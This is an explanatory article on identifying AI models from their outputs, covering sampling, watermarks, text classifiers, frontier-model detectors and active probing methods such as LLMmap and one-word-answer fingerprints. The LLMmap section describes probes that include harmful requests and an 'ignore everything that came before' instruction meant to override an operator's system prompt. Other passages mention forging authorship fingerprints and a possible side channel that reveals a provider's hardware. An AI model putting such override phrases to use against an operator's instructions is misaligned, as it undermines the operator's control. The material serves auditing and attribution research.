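# Identifying AI models and their internal states from their outputs

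## What can be identified, and what leaves a trace

Model identification means working out which AI system produced a given output. It mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Models trained on different data or in different ways predict differently, and some of those differences show in the text. Customers use identification to check that a seller is running the model they pay for. Model owners use it to look for unlicensed copies, regulators to recognise a system they have already tested, and investigators to trace a text or log entry to its source. A related problem is inferring from a model's output what internal state it was in at the time, for example whether something inside it was playing the role that distress plays in people.

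In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asked 165 models trivial questions with one-word answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 tries. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. As far as anyone knows, nobody designed these preferences. A behavioural fingerprint is an unplanted pattern like this that helps to tell one model from others.

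### From prompt to text

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Tokenizers differ between developers, so the same sentence can come to a different number of tokens in different models. The network then computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

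pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that usually lies between 0 and 2. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, work through a toy case. A customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action:

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
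|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability. At T = 1, it is about −0.45 for the most likely token and about −4 for the least likely. Logarithms are convenient because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking logs turns that product into a sum.

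To pick a token, the software draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose share of that interval contains the number. Some services first drop the unlikely candidates, keeping either a fixed number of tokens (top-k) or just enough to reach a set total probability (top-p). The software then appends the chosen token to the input and repeats the calculation. Because each token affects the ones after it, a single different draw early on can change the rest of the text.

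A model's habits lie in the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens, but a finished text records only the tokens it sampled. A single "42" is therefore poor evidence for Qwen3-Max, since GPT-4o produces it too, but thirty in a row is much better evidence.

### What settings and servers change

Temperature changes how often sampling picks a token other than the highest-scoring one, without changing the scores themselves. In the toy case, raising it from 0.5 to 2 cuts the top token's share from 87% to 45%, so the same weights produce noticeably more varied text. At temperature 0, the software takes the highest-scoring token. A seed is the starting value for the pseudo-random generator, so the same seed and the same probabilities produce the same draws.

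The system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. Because it is part of the input, it can shift every probability that follows. It can also spoil a test. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) points out that a service set up as a medical assistant may refuse a code-completion question, which leaves the tester with little to compare. In quantization, the provider stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and the rounding changes the scores a little.

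Serving software also leaves a trace in a model's output, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a Qwen model given the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

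Thinking Machines traced the differences to server load, rather than to the usual explanation that parallel chips finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can change the last digits, which is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. After Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

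This effect is noise to someone trying to identify the model, but it may carry information about the provider. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) looks for the same effect in token probabilities and raises the possibility that an attacker could use it to learn about the provider's hardware, batch size or load.

Outsiders are losing some of their control over these settings. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, they can still set the temperature and request log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, though support varies by model. The seed is deprecated, and OpenAI never guaranteed that it would make outputs repeatable. The company has also deprecated the "system fingerprint", which OpenAI (2023) described as a code identifying the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration behind a reply.

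Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and developers cannot switch off the reasoning these models do before they answer. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that sampling settings for Claude Sonnet 5 "will be ignored", so setting the temperature to 0 there has no effect.

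Bruckner sampled at temperature 1 with reasoning off and excluded models that always reason before answering, so his error rates don't carry over to Claude Fable 5.2.

### What "which model?" can mean

"What produced this?" has at least seven possible answers.

| Level | What it names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Checkpoints that share an ancestry | Qwen, Llama |
| Named version | The model name a provider advertises | GPT-4o |
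| Checkpoint | One saved set of weights | The Qwen3-235B release dated 2507 |
| Fine-tune | A model made by training an existing one further | Cogito v2.1, built on DeepSeek V3 |
| Deployment | A checkpoint with its hardware, software, settings and system prompt | GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure cloud |
| Instance | One running copy or session of a deployment | One agent among hundreds in a log |
| Operator | The person or organisation running it | The holder of the account |

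Model names and weights do not correspond one to one. Bruckner found that OpenRouter's catalogue lists the same checkpoint under several names, such as a rolling "latest" label, a dated one and a free tier. A provider can also change the weights and keep the name. When Claude Fable 5.2 declines a request, Anthropic lets developers have it re-run automatically on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, so neighbouring replies in a single log may come from different checkpoints.

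Identifying a model at one level can settle little at another, as one of Bruckner's cases shows. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own in-house model. Bruckner compared its one-word answers with those of other models on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Two halves of one model's answers are typically 0.140 apart, and answers from two different models are typically 0.463 apart. Palmyra X5's answers were 0.141 from those of the Qwen3-235B release in the table.

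That is strong evidence that the weights are Qwen's, or very close to them. It doesn't show whether Writer trained the model further in ways that one-word answers don't reveal, or whose servers the model runs on. It also isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and Bruckner presents it as a statistical finding with no claim about intent. Knowing the operator likewise didn't reveal whose weights the model used.

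Some levels are also much easier to identify than others. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) took 25 open models and varied the temperature, system prompt and quantization, and in a few cases used copies with their refusal behaviour edited out. This produced 237 configurations. They call these "instances", but they are deployments as the table defines them. They prompted each one for random sequences of two symbols and measured how far the results deviated from true randomness.

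With 32 queries, the method picked the right configuration 77% of the time. Compared with picking a configuration at random, it got the underlying model wrong only 1% as often, but the quantization 19% as often and the system prompt 25% as often. An identification from such a tool could therefore be nearly certain for the model but quite unreliable for its quantization and system prompt.

Individual instances are even harder to identify. Two copies of one deployment run the same weights under the same settings, so word statistics can't distinguish them. An investigator would need server logs or the content of the conversation.

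### Fingerprints, watermarks and signed records

A behavioural fingerprint exists whether or not anyone intended it, while a watermark is a signal the provider deliberately adds during generation. In one common design, the software makes each token more likely to come from a secret, pseudo-random part of the vocabulary, and a detector with the key counts how often the text's tokens do.

The literature disagrees about whether planted fingerprints should be classed as fingerprints or watermarks. To plant one, a developer trains the model to give a peculiar reply to a secret trigger phrase, and can later test a suspected copy by sending the phrase. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts changes of this kind as "invasive" fingerprints. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls that misleading and classes them with watermarks,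 because someone has to embed them. The second grouping is more useful to an investigator because it separates methods that require someone to prepare the model before an incident from those that don't. Unlike a text watermark, a planted fingerprint leaves no sign in ordinary output, so it doesn't help identify the source of a text an investigator already has.

In a signed record, the provider states which deployment produced which output and attaches a cryptographic signature that others can check, so the record does not depend on the output's wording. Watermarks, planted fingerprints and signed records all need the provider's cooperation. Rewriting a text or training a model further can weaken watermarks and planted fingerprints. Fingerprints that are not planted need no cooperation, but Liu and colleagues describe conclusions from them as "generally probabilistic rather than cryptographically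 guaranteed".

### The choices that fix the method

Someone with only an anonymous text is limited to passive attribution, which means comparing the text with known models' writing. A tester with access to a live endpoint can use active probing, choosing the questions and repeating them as often as the budget allows. Bruckner's number test needs many answers to the same question, so it works only on a live endpoint.

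The list of candidates may be closed or open. With a closed list, the method always names a candidate, even when the true source is not on the list. An open list also allows the answer "none of these", which makes the task much harder. When Richardeau and colleagues left a tenth of their configurations off the reference list, their method flagged 41% of the samples from the missing ones as unknown, and only 23% of its "unknown" verdicts were right. Their 77% figure is for a closed list, and real investigators rarely know that their list is complete.

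Identification means choosing among many candidate models, while verification means testing one claim. Li and colleagues tested identification with 27 candidate models behind 18 system prompts. Their first guess was right 80.6% of the time, against about 4% for random guessing, and the right model was among their top five guesses 92.1% of the time. Verification needs only a yes or no answer, but it requires a reference model, which is a trusted copy of the claimed model. Each extra candidate adds another chance of an accidental match, so a test that verifies one claim well can do badly at picking out the right model from many.

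What can be identified also depends on access, which researchers call black-box when they can see only text, grey-box when they also get some internal information such as log-probabilities, and white-box when they have the weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes white-box methods as significantly more reliable than black-box ones, because weights are fixed while outputs vary from one sample to the next. A tester with the weights can also read activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, which may hold information that never appears in the output.

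It helps to consider access to the suspect model separately from access to the candidates. The tester may have only a text from the suspect, while the candidates are models anyone can download. The tester can then run the text through each candidate and see which assigns it the highest probability. Li and colleagues tried this on four small Llama and Qwen models, with 50 responses from each, and each model generally gave the highest probability to its own responses.

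### Measuring error

The false-match rate is the share of false claims that a test accepts, so a test that accepts 30 of 1,000 impostors has a rate of 3%. The false-rejection rate is the share of true claims that a test rejects, so one that rejects 10 of 200 genuine models has a rate of 5%. Most tests compare a score with a threshold, and a stricter threshold lowers the false-match rate but raises the false-rejection rate.

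The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are the same. For Bruckner's full set of questions it is 7.3%, or about 12 of his 165 genuine trials and nearly 2,000 of his 27,060 impostor trials. An auditor whose reference copy runs on different servers should expect more errors, because Bruckner's genuine trials compared two halves of the same batch of answers. When he took the reference from one provider and tested the same model at another, the chance that a genuine pair would look closer than an impostor pair fell from about 97% to 88%.

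Error rates describe a test as a whole, but weighing a particular piece of evidence requires the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If a phrase appears in 30% of model A's replies and 3% of model B's, finding it in a reply gives a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of A over B. At Bruckner's equal-error threshold, a genuine model passes 92.7% of the time and an impostor 7.3%, so a pass gives a likelihood ratio of about 13 in favour of the hypothesis that the model is genuine.

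The ratio multiplies the odds from the other evidence. If a claim was as likely true as false beforehand, a pass brings the odds to 13 to 1 in favour. If the odds were 100 to 1 against, a pass leaves them at about 8 to 1 against.

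## Naming the model behind a text already in hand

The usual tool for passive attribution is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. To build one, the tester sends the same prompts to every candidate model and labels each reply with the model that produced it. Using the same prompts prevents the classifier from relying on differences in topic, as it could if one model had answered mostly cooking questions and another mostly legal ones.

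The tester then turns each reply into numbers. These can be counts of headings, commas, words and word pairs, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a whole text. The classifier learns which numbers go with which model. Some testers also fine-tune the embedding network so that replies from different models get less similar embeddings.

Finally, the tester measures accuracy on replies to prompts the classifier has never seen. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) kept all replies to a given prompt together in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier could not rely on remembering how each model answered a particular question.

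Liu and colleagues cite work by Suzuki and others suggesting that models can be told apart even when trained on identical data, because training involves some randomness. This may help explain why identification works even though developers train their models on much the same text.

### How small differences in wording add up

Suppose models A and B use four words at the invented rates below, and one of them has written a 300-word text. Each occurrence of one of these words adds to a total the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's rate to B's. This amount is positive if A uses the word more often than B does, and negative if A uses it less often.

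| Word | A, per 1,000 words | B, per 1,000 words | Log ratio | Times in text | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| certainly | 2 | 0.5 | 1.386 | 1 | 1.39 |
| overall | 3 | 1 | 1.099 | 2 | 2.20 |
| according | 1 | 4 | −1.386 | 1 | −1.39 |
| the | 60 | 45 | 0.2877 | 17 | 4.89 |
| any other word | 934 | 949.5 | −0.01646 | 279 | −4.59 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 300 | 2.50 |

The score of 2.50 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 12 (e^2.50) in favour of A. "Certainly" and "according" cancel out. "The" adds a lot because it is so common, but the 279 other words, each very slightly more typical of B, offset most of that. A 600-word text with the same proportions would score 5.0, a ratio of nearly 150, which is why longer texts are generally easier to attribute.

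The sum treats every word as an independent draw, which overstates the evidence. A model that opens one summary with "overall" is likely to open the next one the same way, so the second "overall" is weaker evidence than the first. The ratio also compares only A with B, so it can favor one of them even if a third model wrote the text.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, apply the same logic with a language model instead of the word table. They adapt one open model separately to the writing of each of five model families, then check which adapted version gives the text the highest probability, token by token. They also limit how much any one token can count, so that a few unusual tokens can't decide the result.

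### What the classifier picks up

Much of the recent work builds on *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 replies from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned an embedding model on 10,000 replies from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

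To find out where the signal lies, they altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full reply | 97.1% |
| The words, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings, lists and bold text | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
| The reply translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
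| The reply paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| The reply summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Most of the signal is in which words a model uses, since shuffling the words after removing punctuation lowers accuracy by only about six points. Claude used the common words "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". A classifier that saw only the first token of a reply was right about half the time.

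The results for paraphrase and translation are easy to misread. The classifier that scored 91.4% was trained on replies that had all been paraphrased by the same model. Its score shows that much information about the source survives a paraphrase, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary replies would recognise a paraphrased one. An investigator rarely knows which tool, if any, has altered a text.

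Style also identifies a model's family much better than its size or settings. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. When Sun and colleagues sampled one Llama model at five temperatures, the classifier identified the correct temperature for 37.9% of replies, against 20% for guessing.

### Edited texts, short texts and new versions

Modarres and colleagues ran a harder test, with one model from each of eight families and 799 open-ended prompts. Their classifier was right 81.4% of the time on untouched replies, against 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 71.9% when another model had paraphrased the whole reply, and to 55.9% when the researchers also trimmed the opening and ending and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. These figures are well below those of Sun and colleagues, probably in part because Modarres and colleagues had about 800 replies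 per model, rather than 11,000, and used a simpler classifier.

Accuracy on 50-word excerpts from these heavily altered texts was 22% for excerpts from the beginning or middle of a reply and 27% for those from the end. A short text can still be enough to identify the model if nobody has edited it and the model had a real choice in what to write. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), for example, finds that a single answer recommending brands can be enough to identify the system that wrote it.

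How reliably a text can be traced to a model depends heavily on the task the model was given. When Modarres and colleagues trained on three collections of prompts and tested on a fourth, they identified the model behind 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, and 88% of creative texts. They identified it for only 36% of replies that rewrote a supplied text and 39% of replies that combined several sources. When a prompt dictates most of the content, the model has few choices that could reveal its habits. An email that a model tidied up should therefore be harder to attribute than an opinion piece it wrote, although a classifier trained on the same kind of task may do better.

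They also trained on replies in one language and tested on replies in another. A classifier trained on English was right 35% of the time on Persian and 39% on Mandarin. An investigator who has examples in the wrong language faces a situation closer to this test than to Sun and colleagues' translation experiment, where the classifier trained on translated text.

Model updates may be a bigger problem than editing, because a classifier with an excellent published score may already be out of date. Ko and colleagues trained several methods on the oldest of four versions in each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) and tested them on the three later ones. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% on the versions it was trained on to 72.0% on the later ones, and to 65.3% when the kind of document changed as well. Ko and colleagues' own method scored 84.3% on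 the later versions and 74.3% when the kind of document also changed.

### Asking a frontier model who wrote it

An investigator may no longer need to build a classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed a text to a leading AI model and asked which model had written it. They used 2,542 texts by 34 models from 11 labs, split evenly among short stories, news articles and op-eds.

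Five models acted as detectors. Each received one text at a time, without examples, tools, web access or a list of candidates. Its instructions were to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, and name the developer, family and version as precisely as it could. The table gives the share of texts each detector identified correctly.

| Detector | Lab, all texts | Lab, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Lab, texts from the other eight | Family | Exact model |
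|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of texts from the three biggest labs. These included texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which came out after Opus 5.5, so each lab's style seems to carry over between releases. Opus 5.5 did equally well on op-eds in seven other languages, including Hindi and Japanese. It was also right about all 29 texts under 500 words. These results are more encouraging than Ko and colleagues' results on later versions, but their texts were mostly shorter, at 90 to 220 words, and two of their five model families came from other labs.

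Naming the exact version is harder. On the three models that came out before mid-2025, Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half the texts and Fable 5.2 for 64%. On the 24 models from 2026, Opus 5.5 never got the version right, and Fable 5.2 did so once in 1,792 texts. They usually named an older model from the same lab. The likely reason is that a detector learns a model's style from examples in its training data, and recent models have had little time to appear there. An answer such as "Claude Opus 5" is therefore decent evidence that a Claude model wrote the text, but almost no evidence that the model was Opus 5.

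Even Fable 5.2's answers about which lab a text came from call for some caution. It attributed 99.3% of the Claude texts to Anthropic, but also about 13% of other labs' texts. Because other labs' texts far outnumbered Claude's, only 51% of its "Anthropic" answers were correct. The likelihood ratio for an "Anthropic" answer is about 8 (99.3/13), which is useful evidence but far from proof. For "OpenAI" the ratio is about 5, and 39% of those answers were correct. Fable 5.2 named the smaller labs less often, but it was right 79% of the time when it did.

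These shares depend on which models wrote the texts, and 21 of the 34 models came from the smaller labs. An investigator who had other evidence to rule out those labs could trust Fable 5.2's choice among the big three almost completely.

The detectors' explanations are readable and fairly consistent. The three best detectors describe GPT as hedging its claims and pointing out gaps in the evidence, and Claude as dry, fair to opposing views and tending to end quietly. They describe Gemini as piling up adjectives and inventing named sources for its news articles. They also cite punctuation, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks.

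A model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both explained their answers, but they mentioned the traits they attributed to GPT more often when describing other labs' texts than when describing GPT's.

Naming the model behind a text also requires knowing that a model wrote it. Desai and colleagues tested that step separately. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose, it labelled the prose correctly only 81% of the time.

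### Why new open models pass for Claude or GPT

Many of the detectors' mistakes involve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Fable 5.2 correctly named the Chinese lab Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by Kimi K2.6, but for none by the next release, Kimi K3. The three best detectors all attributed to Claude nearly every text by Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese lab, Zhipu. They attributed to GPT most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, xAI's Grok 4.7, and MiniMax's recent models.

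One possible reason is that these models do write like Claude or GPT, because their developers trained them on Claude's or GPT's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Sun and colleagues had already shown that style can spread this way. They could distinguish replies by two models from different families 96.5% of the time, but only 59.8% after training both models on the same ChatGPT dialogues (chance is 50%). They also trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's replies and one on Gemma's, and could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

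The other possibility is that a detector doesn't recognise the model and falls back on a famous name. To tell the two apart, Desai and colleagues checked whether the detectors had found the traits they normally associate with Claude. In most of the open-model texts they attributed to Claude, the detectors had found few of these traits, which suggests a fallback. The exceptions were texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had the same dry wit as Claude's. Fable 5.2 had also identified earlier Kimi models correctly, which counts against a simple fallback, since it could recognise Moonshot's style and no longer found it in Kimi K3.

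To check the detectors' results independently, Desai and colleagues measured the distance between models' styles using the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentence structure and formatting. Two halves of one model's output are about 0.2 apart by this measure. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were only slightly further than 0.2 from their nearest Claude model, while earlier models from the same labs were at least 0.27 from their nearest Claude model. The closer a model's style was to Claude's relative to GPT's, the more often the detectors attributed its text to Claude (a correlation of 0.85). Desai and colleagues conclude that most of the misattributions reflect real similarity.

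That seems to conflict with their finding that most open-model texts attributed to Claude showed few of Claude's traits. Both can be true if a detector that can't identify a model defaults to the famous lab whose models write most similarly, even when the similarity is weak.

The resemblance to Claude looks real for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and outside reports are consistent with it. Desai and colleagues cite a joint advisory in which US agencies report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and an Anthropic report that Zhipu ran a campaign to collect Claude's outputs shortly before GLM-5.3 came out. Whatever the cause, an investigator who finds that a text reads like Claude now has to consider that another model may have written it.

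### Code

Researchers have identified the model behind a piece of code with high accuracy, at least among a few known models, even though the programming task fixes much of what the code has to do. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports up to 95.4% accuracy in identifying which of several models wrote a C program. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) finds that what distinguishes models in JavaScript is the structure of the code. If that holds more widely, running a program through a formatter, which changes only its layout, should leave much of the evidence intact.

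*Code Fingerprints* (2026) covers four models and four programming languages. Its method is designed to separate the features a program shares with other models' solutions from those specific to the model that wrote it. The paper reports reliable attribution across the settings it tested. But the candidate lists in these studies are short, and coding models change at least as fast as chat models. A script found on a compromised server could have come from any of dozens of models or from a person, so high accuracy among four models is weak support for naming its author.

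### When the true author is not among the known models

Sun and colleagues' 97.1% figure applies when the text comes from one of the five models the classifier was trained on. They also trained the classifier with one model left out, then tested it on that model's replies. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. When they left out Claude or Gemini, it also attributed most of the missing model's replies to ChatGPT. An investigator whose list lacks the true author could therefore get the same wrong answer for text after text and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

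More text doesn't solve this. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten models write books averaging 49,000 words. Existing methods' performance fell by as much as 70% when the true author was a model missing from the training set, even with plenty of training books from the other models. The paper's own method held up better. It tracks how predictable each token is to a small language model, and how that predictability changes from one token to the next.

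The usual remedy is to let the classifier decline to answer. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a test of attribution for long texts in several languages, sets a confidence threshold below which a method names no model. Declining counts as a miss if a known model wrote the text and as a success otherwise. The threshold helps only if unfamiliar texts get low scores, and a text by a model trained on Claude's outputs may well get a high score for Claude.

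The problem remains even without a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues' detectors were free to name any model, but they still attributed texts by unfamiliar models to familiar labs. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* that someone can also deliberately rewrite a text to make classifiers name a model that didn't write it.

An investigator can at least estimate the risk from honest but unlisted models before relying on a classifier. They can leave out each known model in turn, as Sun and colleagues did, and count how often the classifier confidently attributes the omitted model's texts to another.

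## Identifying a live model by asking it questions

Active probing compares a live endpoint's answers to chosen questions with a library of answers from known models.

A question helps identify a model if different models answer it differently and each model answers it consistently. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) show that this depends heavily on wording. They gave four models the same list of six African animals and asked each question 20 times. When asked which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four models chose the lion every time. When asked simply to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the giraffe 20 times, Kimi K2.6 the lion 20 times, Claude Sonnet 5 the elephant 18 times and Gemini 3.7 Flash the zebra 17 times. Unlike the first question, the second has no best answer, so the choice depends on each model's tendencies.

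The answer options also affect how well a question distinguishes models. When asked to pick a shape for board-game tokens, all four models chose the meeple, a small wooden figure. Once Yan and colleagues removed the meeple from the list, each model favoured a different shape (the knight, the thimble, the cone or the car). CAPTA automates this process by using language models to propose questions and prune the options. With ten of the resulting questions, it picked the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of trials.

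CAPTA is meant to help websites identify the model behind a visiting AI agent. The site controls the questions, which it presents as a CAPTCHA (a test that normally checks whether a visitor is human), but it sees only which options the agent submits. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), which covers AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, counts such indirect contact as active fingerprinting as long as the tester can submit queries and read the outputs.

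### LLMmap and its eight questions

The best-known early method is LLMmap. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, collected about 50 promising questions and used a search program to find a small set that worked well together. They ended up with eight. The kinds of question they considered include:

- questions about the model itself, such as who created it or when its training data ends
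- harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently
- ethical questions with a predictable answer, such as whether racism is wrong
- sentences that mix several languages

Some questions also include an instruction to ignore everything that came before, which reduces the influence of the operator's system prompt. In one example, adding this instruction raised accuracy by 4%.

To build the library, Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications running 42 model versions, each under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and prompting technique. They trained a small neural network to recognise the model version from its answers, and tested it on system prompts and settings that were not in the training data. The network identified the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight questions, and about 90% with three.

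They also built a version that turns a set of answers into a list of numbers, called a signature, and finds the nearest signature in a database. Anyone can add a new model to the database without retraining the network. Accuracy was 91% for models the network had trained on and 81% for models that had only been added to the database. The second figure matters more to a tester today because new models come out every few weeks.

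LLMmap has done much worse in later tests by other researchers. Li and colleagues used it as a baseline in the AdaptPrint test described earlier, where many of the system prompts were long. When the reference answers came from a plain system prompt, LLMmap's first guess was right 36.6% of the time. This rose to 57.4% when the references came from the other system prompts and there were 12 candidates instead of 27.

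Its questions are also easy to detect. Li and colleagues ran the eight questions through commercial safety filters, and one filter flagged four of them as attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A filter for off-topic requests rejected 133 of 144 combinations of question and service. Pasquini and colleagues had found that accuracy fell by more than half if an application altered its refusals and its answers about its identity. Switching to other kinds of question restored most of the accuracy.

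Most newer methods use prompts for something more ordinary, such as a colour or a list of numbers, and treat how often the model gives each answer as evidence.

### One-word answers

Bruckner's study of 165 models is the clearest example. He gave each model ten tasks: pick a random number up to 100, a random number up to 10, a favourite number, a random letter, word, colour, animal and city, and a favourite colour, and flip a coin. He posed each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 combinations, which he calls cells. He asked each question 30 times per model, or 15 times for the most expensive models. Collecting the answers took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

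The answers were far from random. In the median cell, a model gave its favourite answer 71% of the time.

To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If P and Q are the two models' answer distributions and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x) / M(x)]

Each sum runs over all possible answers x, and an answer with probability zero adds nothing. Suppose a fair coin toss picks one of the two models, and that model gives a single answer. The divergence is the average information, in bits, that the answer provides about which model it came from. Bruckner compared Palmyra X5 with Qwen using this divergence averaged over all the cells, which gives a scale from 0 to 1.

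Suppose model A outputs 42, 37 and 57 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while model B outputs 47 and 42 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

| Answer | A | B | Average | A's term | B's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.257 | −0.161 |
| 37 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 57 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.757 | 0.639 |

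The average of 0.757 and 0.639 is about 0.70 bits. Most of that comes from answers that only one of the models gives. An answer of 42 is much less informative because both models give it.

This calculation assumes that the tester knows the true probabilities. In practice the tester has only a sample, and small samples make a model look different from itself. With one answer from each side, the measured divergence is 0 bits if the answers agree and 1 bit if they don't. Two answers from A agree 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), so A appears to be 0.62 bits from itself on average. An answer from A and one from B agree only if both are 42, which happens 10% of the time, so A appears to be 0.90 bits from B on average. The true values are 0 and 0.70, so the gap between the two cases shrinks from 0.70 to 0.28. With 15 answers from each side, the averages are about 0.05 and 0.71, and the two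 cases are easy to tell apart.

Bruckner's data show a similar pattern. He split each model's answers into two halves, usually of 15 answers per cell. For a single cell, the median divergence was 0.075 between halves from the same model and 0.489 between halves from different models. Many individual cells are still misleading. Checking a claimed identity with one random cell gives an equal error rate of 23.3%. The rate falls to 10.6% with eight cells, or about 120 queries, and to 9.5% with 16. Using all 40 gives the 7.3% reported earlier, so most of the improvement comes from the first eight cells.

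Answer distributions also reveal something about a model's ancestry. For each model, Bruckner found the other model with the most similar answers and guessed that the two belonged to the same family. The guess was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. It was right for 90% of GPT models but only 58% of Claude models and 55% of Gemini models. Further training can hide a model's origins. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models is built from Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

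### Naming the exact model from few answers

Bruckner's test compares whole distributions, so it needs many answers to each question. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, gets by with one. He used the answers from *The One-Word Census* (2026), his earlier survey, in which he asked models to name a bird, a smell, a villain and so on, eight times each. Instead of measuring a distance, he calculates how probable the new answers would be for each known model and picks the model with the highest total. The score for a model m is

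Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

where n is how often m gave that answer in the library, N is how many times it answered the question, and V is roughly the number of different answers all the models gave. The 0.1 stops a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out.

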